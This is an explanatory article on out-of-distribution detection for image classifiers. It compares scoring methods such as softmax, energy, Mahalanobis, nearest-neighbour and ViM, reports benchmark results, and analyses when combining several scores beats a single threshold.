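# Out-of-distribution detection with several different scores, compared with one score taken at several network layers

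## What is an OOD score, and what are the two ways of using several?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign a mountain, a page of handwriting or plain static to one of the ten, because those are its only possible outputs. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or pass them to a person.

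Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector's builders usually do not know in advance what that distribution will be. Most of the research is on image classifiers, where OOD normally means that the picture shows something outside the training classes. For a classifier of dogs and cats, a sharp picture of a car is OOD, while a blurred picture of a dog is still ID.

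### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logits f₁, …, f_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, with nothing set aside for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits, so a difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1 between the two classes. Training produces such differences on the training images, but it does not prevent them on other inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

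A theorem explains this for ReLU networks, a very common kind whose units replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes the top probability tend to 1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually stays inside a single region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly cover images. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax does not fix the problem, because the gaps still grow without limit.

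Confidence is still useful for detection, because a detector only needs in-distribution inputs to usually score higher than OOD inputs. In the noise experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, even though the noise images' top probability averaged 91%.

### A score and a threshold

A post-hoc detector exploits such a ranking without retraining the network. It computes an OOD score s(x) for the input x, higher when x looks less like the training data, and compares it with a threshold τ:

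declare x OOD if s(x) > τ, and ID otherwise.

Setting τ requires only ID data. For a distance score, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes choosing the share α of ID inputs that may be flagged by mistake, sorting the scores of n ID inputs from low to high, and setting τ to the score at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 inputs and α = 5%, τ is the 950th score, and 50 inputs lie above it. It is safer to use held-out inputs, called the calibration set, because a network tends to fit its training images more tightly than new ones.

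The recipe controls mistakes on ID inputs but gives no guarantee for OOD inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without some prior knowledge of the possible OOD distributions, so researchers measure detection on test datasets.

### Three measures, and a trap in their names

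The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly declares OOD. The recipe above fixes it at roughly α.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. A lower FPR95 is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

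FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers disagree about which class is positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. But it does affect FPR95, which has the meaning given above only when ID is the positive class. When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

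The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. Suppose 90 of 100 OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 10 score below every ID input. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID inputs also accepts those 10 OOD inputs, so the first version gives 10%. Catching 95 of the OOD inputs requires a threshold low enough to flag every ID input, so the second version gives 100%. The AUROC is 90% either way. All FPR95 figures below treat ID as the positive class.

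Signs vary too. Many papers define a "confidence score" that is higher for ID inputs, and the formulas below reverse it where necessary.

### Seven scores

The first difference between the scores is which part of the network they use. Let z be the feature vector, the activations at the layer just before the logits.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. As an OOD score it is

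s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

and it depends only on how far the winning class leads the others.

**Energy** comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its usual form it is

s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

and it depends on how large the logits are as well as on the gaps between them. The sum is mostly the work of the largest logit, so energy is close to that logit with its sign reversed.

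If the logits are (5, 2, 1), their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The top probability is 148.4/158.5 = 0.936, so the softmax score is 0.064. The energy is −log 158.5 = −5.07. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives (2, −1, −2). The gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax score is still 0.064, but the energy rises to −2.07. An input with low logits for every class can therefore look normal by its softmax score and unusual by its energy.

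Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, had a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an OOD picture of a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Over six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, so it is useful to look at both measures.

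**Mahalanobis distance** leaves the logits aside and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix C that all classes share. The score is

s(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

the squared distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance rescales the directions, so that a step of a given length counts for less where the training features themselves vary a lot. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having the same shape.

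**Relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts a background term:

s(x) = minᵢ [MDᵢ(z) − MD₀(z)]

Here MDᵢ is the distance to class i as above, and MD₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. The score measures how much farther the input is from its closest class than from the training data as a whole. Ren, Fort and colleagues designed it for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes (*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, 2021).

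They trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and split the plain distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance helped distinguish the two datasets. The remaining directions contributed about equally for both and obscured the difference. Subtracting MD₀ nearly cancels these contributions, and AUROC rose from 75% to 81%. However, with a large pre-trained vision transformer that they fine-tuned on the ID data, the plain distance did slightly better (94.4% against 93.1%).

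**K-nearest-neighbour distance** drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, z̄ = z/‖z‖, and store those of the training set. The score is

s(x) = ‖z̄ − z̄₍ₖ₎‖

where z̄₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. It depends on how sparsely training examples populate the neighbourhood of the input. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. On the same CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 was 29% for this distance and 38% for Mahalanobis. The price is that the detector must keep the training features and search them for every new input.

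**Gram-matrix deviation** examines hidden layers. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If Fᵢₚ is the response of channel i at position p, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ Fⱼₚ, which are large when channels i and j respond strongly in the same places. Magesh and colleagues describe the score as the sum of the deviations of these entries from the range they covered on the training data. In its simplest form that is

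s(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, lowᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ, Gᵢⱼ − highᵢⱼ)

with low and high the smallest and largest training values of each entry. Working versions also rescale the deviations and add them up over several layers. The score picks up unfamiliar combinations of patterns, including textures, whatever class the network ends up predicting.

**ViM**, short for virtual-logit matching, mixes features and logits. Training features tend to lie near a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. Let r be the part of z that sticks out of that subspace. Then, up to a rescaling that does not alter the ranking,

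s(x) = α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

where the constant α brings the two terms to a comparable size. The second term is the energy. ViM is high when the features leave the usual subspace, when the logits are small, or both.

The distinction between logits and features matters because the last layer discards information. In ResNet-18, a common network for CIFAR-10, z has 512 entries, and each of the ten logits is a weighted sum of them. A change in z that leaves all ten logits unchanged cannot affect the softmax score or the energy, but it can change the feature-based scores a lot. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses this difference to explain why no single detector is best everywhere.

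### OpenOOD, the common test

Early papers each chose their own OOD datasets, which made their results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 35 methods into one code base and ran them on shared benchmarks. Each OOD benchmark takes one whole dataset as ID and two groups of other datasets as OOD. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID data in what the images show, while far-OOD sets also differ clearly in style. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also contain everyday objects. The far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, textures and scenes. Overlaps had to be removed by hand, including 1,207 TinyImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

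*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark and tightened its rules. It gives detectors with adjustable settings separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not occur in the test sets. "Near" and "far" are hard to define by meaning for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so it groups the OOD sets by how difficult they were for detectors. It also treats OOD as the positive class, whereas the first version treated ID as positive, so FPR95 is defined differently in the two versions.

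The AUROC results of Zhang and colleagues for the seven scores, in per cent, are these:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
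| K-nearest-neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Gram-matrix deviation | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

Near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection in every row. The best score changes from column to column: nearest neighbours, then ViM, then relative Mahalanobis, then ViM again. On ImageNet-1K, ViM is the best far-OOD score by more than two points, but it does worse than the plain softmax baseline on near-OOD.

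*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 scores on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark with a different software library. Gram was the best single score on far-OOD, at 93.3%, more than twenty points higher than in the Gram row of the table. This difference suggests that, at least for Gram, the implementation matters about as much as the idea behind the score.

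### Two ways of using several scores

If no single score is best everywhere, a detector can use several. A grid shows which ones are available, with a row for each score function and a column for each place in the network. A letter means the score can be computed at that place, and a dash means it is undefined or not normally used there.

| Score function | Early layer | Middle layer | Last feature layer | Logits |
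|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | – | – | – | P |
| Energy | – | – | – | E |
| Mahalanobis | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | – |
| K-nearest-neighbour | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | – |
| Gram-matrix deviation | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | – |
| ViM | – | – | V (with the logits) | – |

*Score combination* uses entries from different rows. An example is K₃, which measures how isolated the input is among the training features, together with E, which measures how strongly the classes respond to it. *Layer stacking* merges entries from one row, such as M₁, M₂ and M₃. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances, which they called a "feature ensemble".

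Novello and colleagues draw the same distinction. They write that most earlier work on combining OOD scores applies a single score function across the layers of a network, whereas their own detectors combine scores from several different functions. They add that many of their scores do not require access to the network's internal features. A user who receives only the logits from someone else's model can therefore still combine some scores, but cannot apply one score across several layers.

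The two practices have the same mathematical form. In both, the detector computes d numbers for each input and collects them in a score vector, s(x) = (s₁(x), …, s_d(x)), a point in d dimensions. A decision region A replaces the threshold, and the detector declares x OOD when s(x) falls inside A. When d = 1 and A is the set of all numbers above τ, this is the ordinary threshold rule. Any method for drawing A for (K₃, E) can also be applied to (M₁, M₂, M₃). The practices differ in what the coordinates measure, since those of (K₃, E) measure different properties of the input, while those of (M₁, M₂, M₃) measure the same property at different network layers.

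A detector can do both. Magesh and colleagues combine Mahalanobis distances and Gram deviations from several layers with the energy. In the grid, these are several entries from each of two rows and one entry from a third. Even a detector that uses only the Gram score and the energy combines layers when its Gram score is a sum over them.

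## Why do different scores flag different inputs?

The formula of the last layer shows which information in the features it discards. The layer computes the K logits from the D features as

f = Wz + b

where W is a matrix of weights with K rows and D columns, and b holds one constant per class. If the features change from z to z + v, the logits change by Wv. For some directions v the weights cancel out and Wv = 0. A move in such a direction changes no logit-based score, but it can change a distance in feature space.

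These directions make up the null space of W. It has at least D − K dimensions, which is 502 out of 512 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1,048 out of 2,048 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the argument to hidden layers too. When a layer's weight matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, adding a vector from the matrix's null space to the layer's input does not change the layer's output.

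### An example with two classes and three features

Let the logits be

f₁ = 2z₁ + z₃ and f₂ = 2z₂ + z₃.

The null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −2), since 2·1 − 2 = 0 in both formulas. Suppose the training features have mean (3, 1, 4) for class 1 and (1, 3, 4) for class 2, and that within each class the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The Mahalanobis score is then the squared Euclidean distance to the nearer mean. It averages a little under 3 for ID inputs and exceeds 7.8 for fewer than 5% of them.

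| Input | Features | Logits | Softmax score | Energy | Squared distance to nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the mean of class 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (10, 6) | 0.02 | −10.02 | 0 |
| B, moved along the null space | (5, 3, 0) | (10, 6) | 0.02 | −10.02 | 24 |
| C, halfway between the classes | (2, 2, 4) | (8, 8) | 0.50 | −8.69 | 2 |

Input B is A plus (2, 2, −4). Its logits are the same as A's, so no threshold on the softmax score or the energy can separate the two. B's squared distance of 24 is far above 7.8, so the distance score flags it.

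Input C is the opposite case. Its two logits are equal, so its softmax score is 0.5, the highest possible with two classes, and the softmax rule flags it. Distance misses it, because its squared distance is only 2, less than the average for training inputs. A near-OOD picture that mixes traits of two known classes could produce similar values. Energy also misses C, because its score of −8.69 is within one standard deviation (about 2) of the ID average.

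The distance score's weakness grows with the number of features. With 512 uncorrelated features of variance 1, the squared distance from a training input to its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Lying halfway between the two classes would still add only 2, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Ren and colleagues designed relative Mahalanobis distance to counter this effect.

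The exact null-space argument assumes more features than classes. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, so the model's W may have no null space. The scores can still disagree because they weight directions differently. If the training features hardly vary in some direction and the logits barely depend on it, a small step in that direction changes the Mahalanobis distance a lot but the energy very little.

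### The two weaknesses in real images

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by the team that created NuSA, the null-space score of the 2020 paper. The team altered images drastically while changing their features only within the null space. The altered images no longer resembled any training image, but the classifier remained highly confident about them.

NuSA measures the angle between z and the subspace that affects the logits, and a larger angle means the input is more likely OOD. Wang and colleagues tested it on a large ImageNet classifier. On Textures, a set of close-up patterns, it reached an AUROC of 95.5%, better than any logit or softmax score they tried. It did worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. They attribute this to the fact that NuSA doesn't take into account which class the input resembles, and plants differ from some ImageNet classes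 only in fine detail.

The clearest evidence for the converse weakness comes from pictures that show two known classes at once. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, collected 2,000 photographs in which at least two different ImageNet classes fill a large part of the frame. With a ResNet-50, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 67.5% on these photographs, and the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer reached only 38.9%. A value below 50% means that these photographs usually lay closer to a class mean than ordinary ImageNet pictures did, as C does in the example. A control set from the same source, with only one of the classes per picture, gave nearly 50% for every score, so the result is due to the second object rather than the change of dataset. The gap was smaller with a vision transformer, which gave 71.9% for the softmax score and 63.4% for the Mahalanobis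 distance.

### Single scores on near-OOD and far-OOD data

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that these mechanisms suggest. Scores based on the classifier's output work well on near-OOD inputs close to a decision boundary but are overconfident far from the training data. Distance scores work well on far-OOD inputs but have trouble with near-OOD inputs close to a training class.

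Novello and colleagues' 2024 results partly fit the rule. Ten of their 28 scores appear below, with AUROC in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Entropy and GEN, a generalised form of entropy, measure how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. SCALE rescales the features before the last layer computes the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
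|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.3 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Entropy | 88.5 | 90.3 | 80.2 | 78.1 | **83.8** | 90.7 |
| GEN | 89.0 | 90.9 | **80.5** | 79.1 | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| Energy | 87.8 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 90.4 |
| Energy with SCALE | 51.0 | 47.6 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 82.2 | **93.0** |
| Mahalanobis | 84.0 | 91.1 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 64.0 | 79.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 85.9 | 92.3 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
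| K-nearest-neighbour | **90.8** | 92.7 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 90.8 |
| Gram-matrix deviation | 76.5 | **93.2** | 63.2 | **86.5** | 68.1 | 83.5 |
| ViM | 86.4 | 90.4 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 91.6 |

The bold figures mark the best of all 28 scores in each column, and five different scores are best in at least one of the six columns. Gram's results differ most between far-OOD and near-OOD. On CIFAR-10, it is the best score on far-OOD at 93.2% (93.3% in the paper's main results), but it reaches only 76.5% on near-OOD, well below the softmax baseline. On CIFAR-100, it is again best on far-OOD, but trails GEN, the best score on near-OOD, by 17 points there. A plausible explanation is that Gram detects unusual combinations of low-level patterns, which are present in the handwritten digits and close-up textures of the far-OOD sets, while the near-OOD sets are everyday photographs much like the training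 images.

This rule has exceptions. K-nearest-neighbour distance is a distance score, but it is the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10. Energy with SCALE is the best far-OOD score on ImageNet-200 but is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. So a score's family is a weak guide to its results, and a score that does best on one dataset can fail on another.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, report results for separate OOD datasets, which makes the contrast sharper. They tested 14 scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SSB-Hard contains the classes of a larger version of ImageNet that are closest in meaning to the 1,000 training classes. These are the AUROCs for six of the scores, in per cent:

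| Score | Textures | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest-neighbour | 97.6 | 64.3 |
| ViM | 97.5 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 55.3 |
| Energy | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 78.2 |

The scores rank in almost the opposite order on SSB-Hard and Textures. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the best of all 14 scores on SSB-Hard and the worst on Textures. The difference may come from its formula, which subtracts an input's distance from the training data as a whole. A texture is far from that data as well as from every class mean, so the subtraction removes much of the signal. Compared with plain Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance performs 6 points worse on Textures and 23 points better on SSB-Hard.

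MaxCos, a cosine-similarity score, had the highest average of any single score over the eight OOD datasets, at 88.4%. But it reached only 69.6% on SSB-Hard, the dataset with the OOD inputs most like the training data, which was six points below the softmax baseline.

### Has a later score settled the matter?

Newer scores have raised average performance, but as of 2026 none is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on four ID datasets and two kinds of network. It groups the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their measured distance from the ID images, and uses statistical tests to find which scores are indistinguishable from the best.

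On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were most consistently the best scores on near-OOD data. On far-OOD data, the best scores were those that use the geometry of the features, such as fDBD, which measures the distance to the decision boundaries. This roughly matches Rakotoarivony's rule, but the rule did not hold on a fine-tuned vision transformer. There, no family of scores dominated on near-OOD data, and the best scores on far-OOD data were mostly those that, like ViM, measure how far the features lie outside their usual subspace.

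They attribute the difference to how tightly each class's training features cluster and how well the class means align with the rows of W. The means and rows were closely aligned in VGG-13 but not in the transformer. A predictor trained only on VGG-13 networks used eight such measurements to shortlist about 8 of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist had 55% to 80% less shortfall from the overall best than any fixed score did. A list of eight has an advantage over a single score, but the shortfall was also smaller than with random shortlists of the same size, by 36% on near and middle OOD data and 65% on far-OOD data. On 47 ImageNet models, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. Which score suits a network is therefore partly predictable, but so far only between closely related networks.

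They also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. No detector was best for all 56.

In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues tested 16 existing detectors on five combinations of network and ID dataset. If one leaves out the two that combine separate scores, the leaders by average AUROC were these:

| Network and ID dataset | Best single score | AUROC |
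|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | K-nearest-neighbour (tied with CoRP) | 81.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis on length-1 features | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SCALE | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Mahalanobis on length-1 features | 84.1 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | ViM | 89.6 |

CoRP is a score based on cosine similarity, and Swin-B is another vision transformer. Scaling the features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance gives the best average of any single score, 83.6%, compared with 74.5% for the plain version. It is still four points behind SCALE on ResNet-50. CORE, which adds two scores together, leads in three of the five settings.

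Part of the variation between scores comes from how much calibration data they need. In this test, k-nearest-neighbour distance reached only 44.8% on ViT-B/16, worse than guessing, when the detectors had about 1% of the ImageNet training images, or 13 per class. With the full training set, it reached 77.8%. Having few stored examples affects a neighbour search more than it affects a class mean.

### Many scores are near-duplicates

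A long list of scores is not a long list of independent opinions. Energy and the largest logit are an easy case, because for K classes

maxᵢ fᵢ ≤ log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ fᵢ + log K.

The gap between energy and the largest logit nearly vanishes when one logit is clearly larger than the rest. The results of Novello and colleagues reflect this: with SCALE, or with ASH, which removes small activations, the two scores' AUROCs differ by at most 0.04 points in each of the six columns. Equal AUROCs alone wouldn't prove that two scores flag the same inputs, but here the formula explains why they do.

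Other scores are equivalent to each other. If one score is an increasing function of another, both rank all inputs in the same order, so they flag the same inputs when their thresholds are matched. Guille-Escuret and colleagues left out one version of the DOCTOR score because it was equivalent to the softmax score in their setting.

They computed covariance matrices for the remaining 17 scores on held-out ImageNet images, one for a vision transformer and one for a ResNet-50. When several scores were highly correlated, they kept the one that best detected the classifier's mistakes on ID images. They also dropped two scores that were almost useless for that purpose. This left eight scores for each network, but only five were the same for both, so two scores can be redundant on one network and not on another. The transformer's list included the softmax score and the largest logit, while the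 ResNet's included ViM.

Novello and colleagues also found that some of their 28 scores capture complementary information and others are redundant. Their scatter plots of three scores show that ImageNet-200 and Textures separate better using two scores together than using either alone. They chose these three because they were uncorrelated, so the plots don't show how well a typical combination works.

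Correlation on ID data doesn't prove that two scores are redundant. They could still differ on OOD images, in which case a detector would benefit from using both. Testing for redundancy therefore requires comparing the scores on OOD data.

### Do logits and distances agree on the class?

Rakotoarivony compared two classifiers built on the same network. One picks the class with the largest logit, and the other picks the class whose mean is nearest in feature space. The table gives the share of images on which both picked the same class. BiT is a large convolutional network.

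| Dataset | ViT | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 90% | 74% |
| Places | 66% | 52% |
| SUN | 65% | 50% |
| Textures | 43% | 38% |
| iNaturalist | 43% | 32% |

Agreement is high on ImageNet because training pulls the features of each class towards their mean and aligns the means with the rows of W. In a well-trained network, the largest logit and the nearest mean therefore tend to indicate the same class. Training does not enforce this for other images. The transformer is a ViT-B/16, whose W may have no null space, yet its two classifiers disagree on 57% of iNaturalist images, so lost information is not the only source of disagreement.

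Disagreement between the classifiers can serve as a crude detector. With the ViT, flagging every image on which they disagree would catch 57% of iNaturalist and 34% of Places, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With BiT it would catch 68% and 48%, but at a false-alarm rate of 26%. Rakotoarivony uses agreement as a stand-in for the covariance between two scores, but it is indirect because two classifiers can choose different classes for an image that both of their scores flag as unusual, or the same class for an image that neither score flags.

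### Every score has inputs that it misses

Magesh and colleagues cite a general argument against relying on one score: for any score, one can construct an OOD distribution that it detects poorly. For a logit-based score, this distribution can consist of images whose features equal those of ID images plus a vector from the null space. Their scores have exactly the same distribution as the ID scores, so the AUROC is 50%. For a general score, one can replace each ID image with a different image that has the same score. Many such images usually exist, because an image consists of thousands of pixel values and the score is one number.

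*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about the out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions. This includes methods that use several scores, because an unfamiliar image can match the training data on all of them.

A second score therefore reduces the number of OOD inputs that escape detection, but some can still escape. In the three-feature example, the softmax score misses B and the distance misses C, but together they detect both. The benefit depends on which OOD inputs the system receives and how many additional false alarms the second score causes.

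## When does a region over several scores beat the best single threshold?

Whether a region over two scores beats a threshold on one depends on how ID and OOD inputs are distributed over the two scores. Someone who knew both distributions could work out the best region exactly.

### The best region when both distributions are known

Let p_ID(s) and p_OOD(s) be the probability densities of the score vector s for ID and OOD inputs. The task is to find the region A that contains the largest share of OOD inputs while its share of ID inputs, the false-alarm rate, stays within a limit α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives the solution:

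A = {s : p_OOD(s) / p_ID(s) > c}

The quotient is the likelihood ratio, and c is as low as the limit α allows.

If we divide the plane into small cells, adding a cell to A raises the false-alarm rate by the cell's share of the ID inputs and the detection rate by its share of the OOD inputs. A cell with 2% of the OOD inputs and 0.1% of the ID inputs has a ratio of 20, while a cell with 3% and 0.2% has a ratio of 15. The best region is the one we get by adding cells from the highest ratio down until their ID shares add up to α. Any other region with the same false-alarm rate replaces some of these cells with cells of a lower ratio, so it detects fewer OOD inputs.

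In *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026) apply the lemma to medical tests that combine several blood markers. They note that the likelihood ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, and therefore the highest AUROC.

With known distributions, an additional score can never hurt. Every region over s₁ alone is also a region over (s₁, s₂) that happens to ignore s₂, so the best region over two scores is at least as good as the best over one. The ratio also shows when the second score helps, because it splits into two factors:

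p_OOD(s₁, s₂) / p_ID(s₁, s₂) = [p_OOD(s₁) / p_ID(s₁)] × [p_OOD(s₂ | s₁) / p_ID(s₂ | s₁)]

Here p(s₂ | s₁) is the density of the second score among inputs with the same first score. If the last factor is always 1, the second score adds nothing. It helps only if ID and OOD inputs with the same first score tend to have different second scores, as inputs A and B did in the three-feature example.

### What goes wrong in practice

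Medical researchers have blood samples from both sick and healthy people, so they can estimate both densities. The builders of an OOD detector usually have only ID data, so they have to choose a region without knowing p_OOD. An additional score is then no longer guaranteed to do no harm.

Adding an uninformative score can lower detection. Suppose s₁ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 on ID inputs and 1.5 on OOD inputs. A threshold on s₁ with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 44% of the OOD inputs. Now suppose we add an independent score s₂ that has the same distribution for both groups, and flag an input when either score is too high. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each score can have a false-alarm rate of only about 2.5%, and detection drops to 34%. The likelihood ratio does not depend on s₂, but to use it we must know that s₂ is uninformative.

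The ID density is also uncertain because one has to estimate it from a finite calibration set. Sewak and colleagues point out that joint densities are hard to estimate when the data are not Gaussian, and that the most flexible methods need large samples. Dividing each score's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two scores and 10,000 for four. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, only 250 of those would fall inside the decision region, and one would have to estimate its whole boundary from them.

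Novello and colleagues observed that combining more than four scores seemed to leave the AUROC unchanged or lower it. Possible causes include estimation error and a redundant or weak fifth score.

### Two scores that rise together

The effect of redundancy is easiest to see with Gaussian scores. Let both scores have variance 1 and correlation r, with the same correlation among ID inputs as among OOD inputs. The ID mean is (0, 0) and the OOD mean is m = (m₁, m₂). With S as the covariance matrix, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

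log [p_OOD(s) / p_ID(s)] = mᵀS⁻¹s − ½ mᵀS⁻¹m

which is linear in s. The best region is therefore everything on one side of a straight line, and the best combined score is the weighted sum t = wᵀs with weights w = S⁻¹m.

Define d² = mᵀS⁻¹m. The combined score t has mean 0 on ID inputs, mean d² on OOD inputs, and variance d² on both. The difference between a random OOD value and a random ID value therefore has mean d² and variance 2d². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

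AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Sewak and colleagues obtain the same formula as a special case of their method.

A single score with a shift of 1.5 has d = 1.5 and an AUROC of 85.6%. The table shows the performance of the best rule over two scores.

| Correlation r | Both scores shifted by 1.5 | Only the first shifted by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
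| −0.5 | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| 0 | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.8 | 86.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.9% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, adding a second, equally good score raises the AUROC by 7.7 points when the two scores are uncorrelated, but by only 1.2 points when r = 0.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rate rises from 44% with one score to 68% with two uncorrelated scores, but only to 47% when r = 0.8. At r = 0.8, the two scores share most of their random variation, so averaging them cancels little of it.

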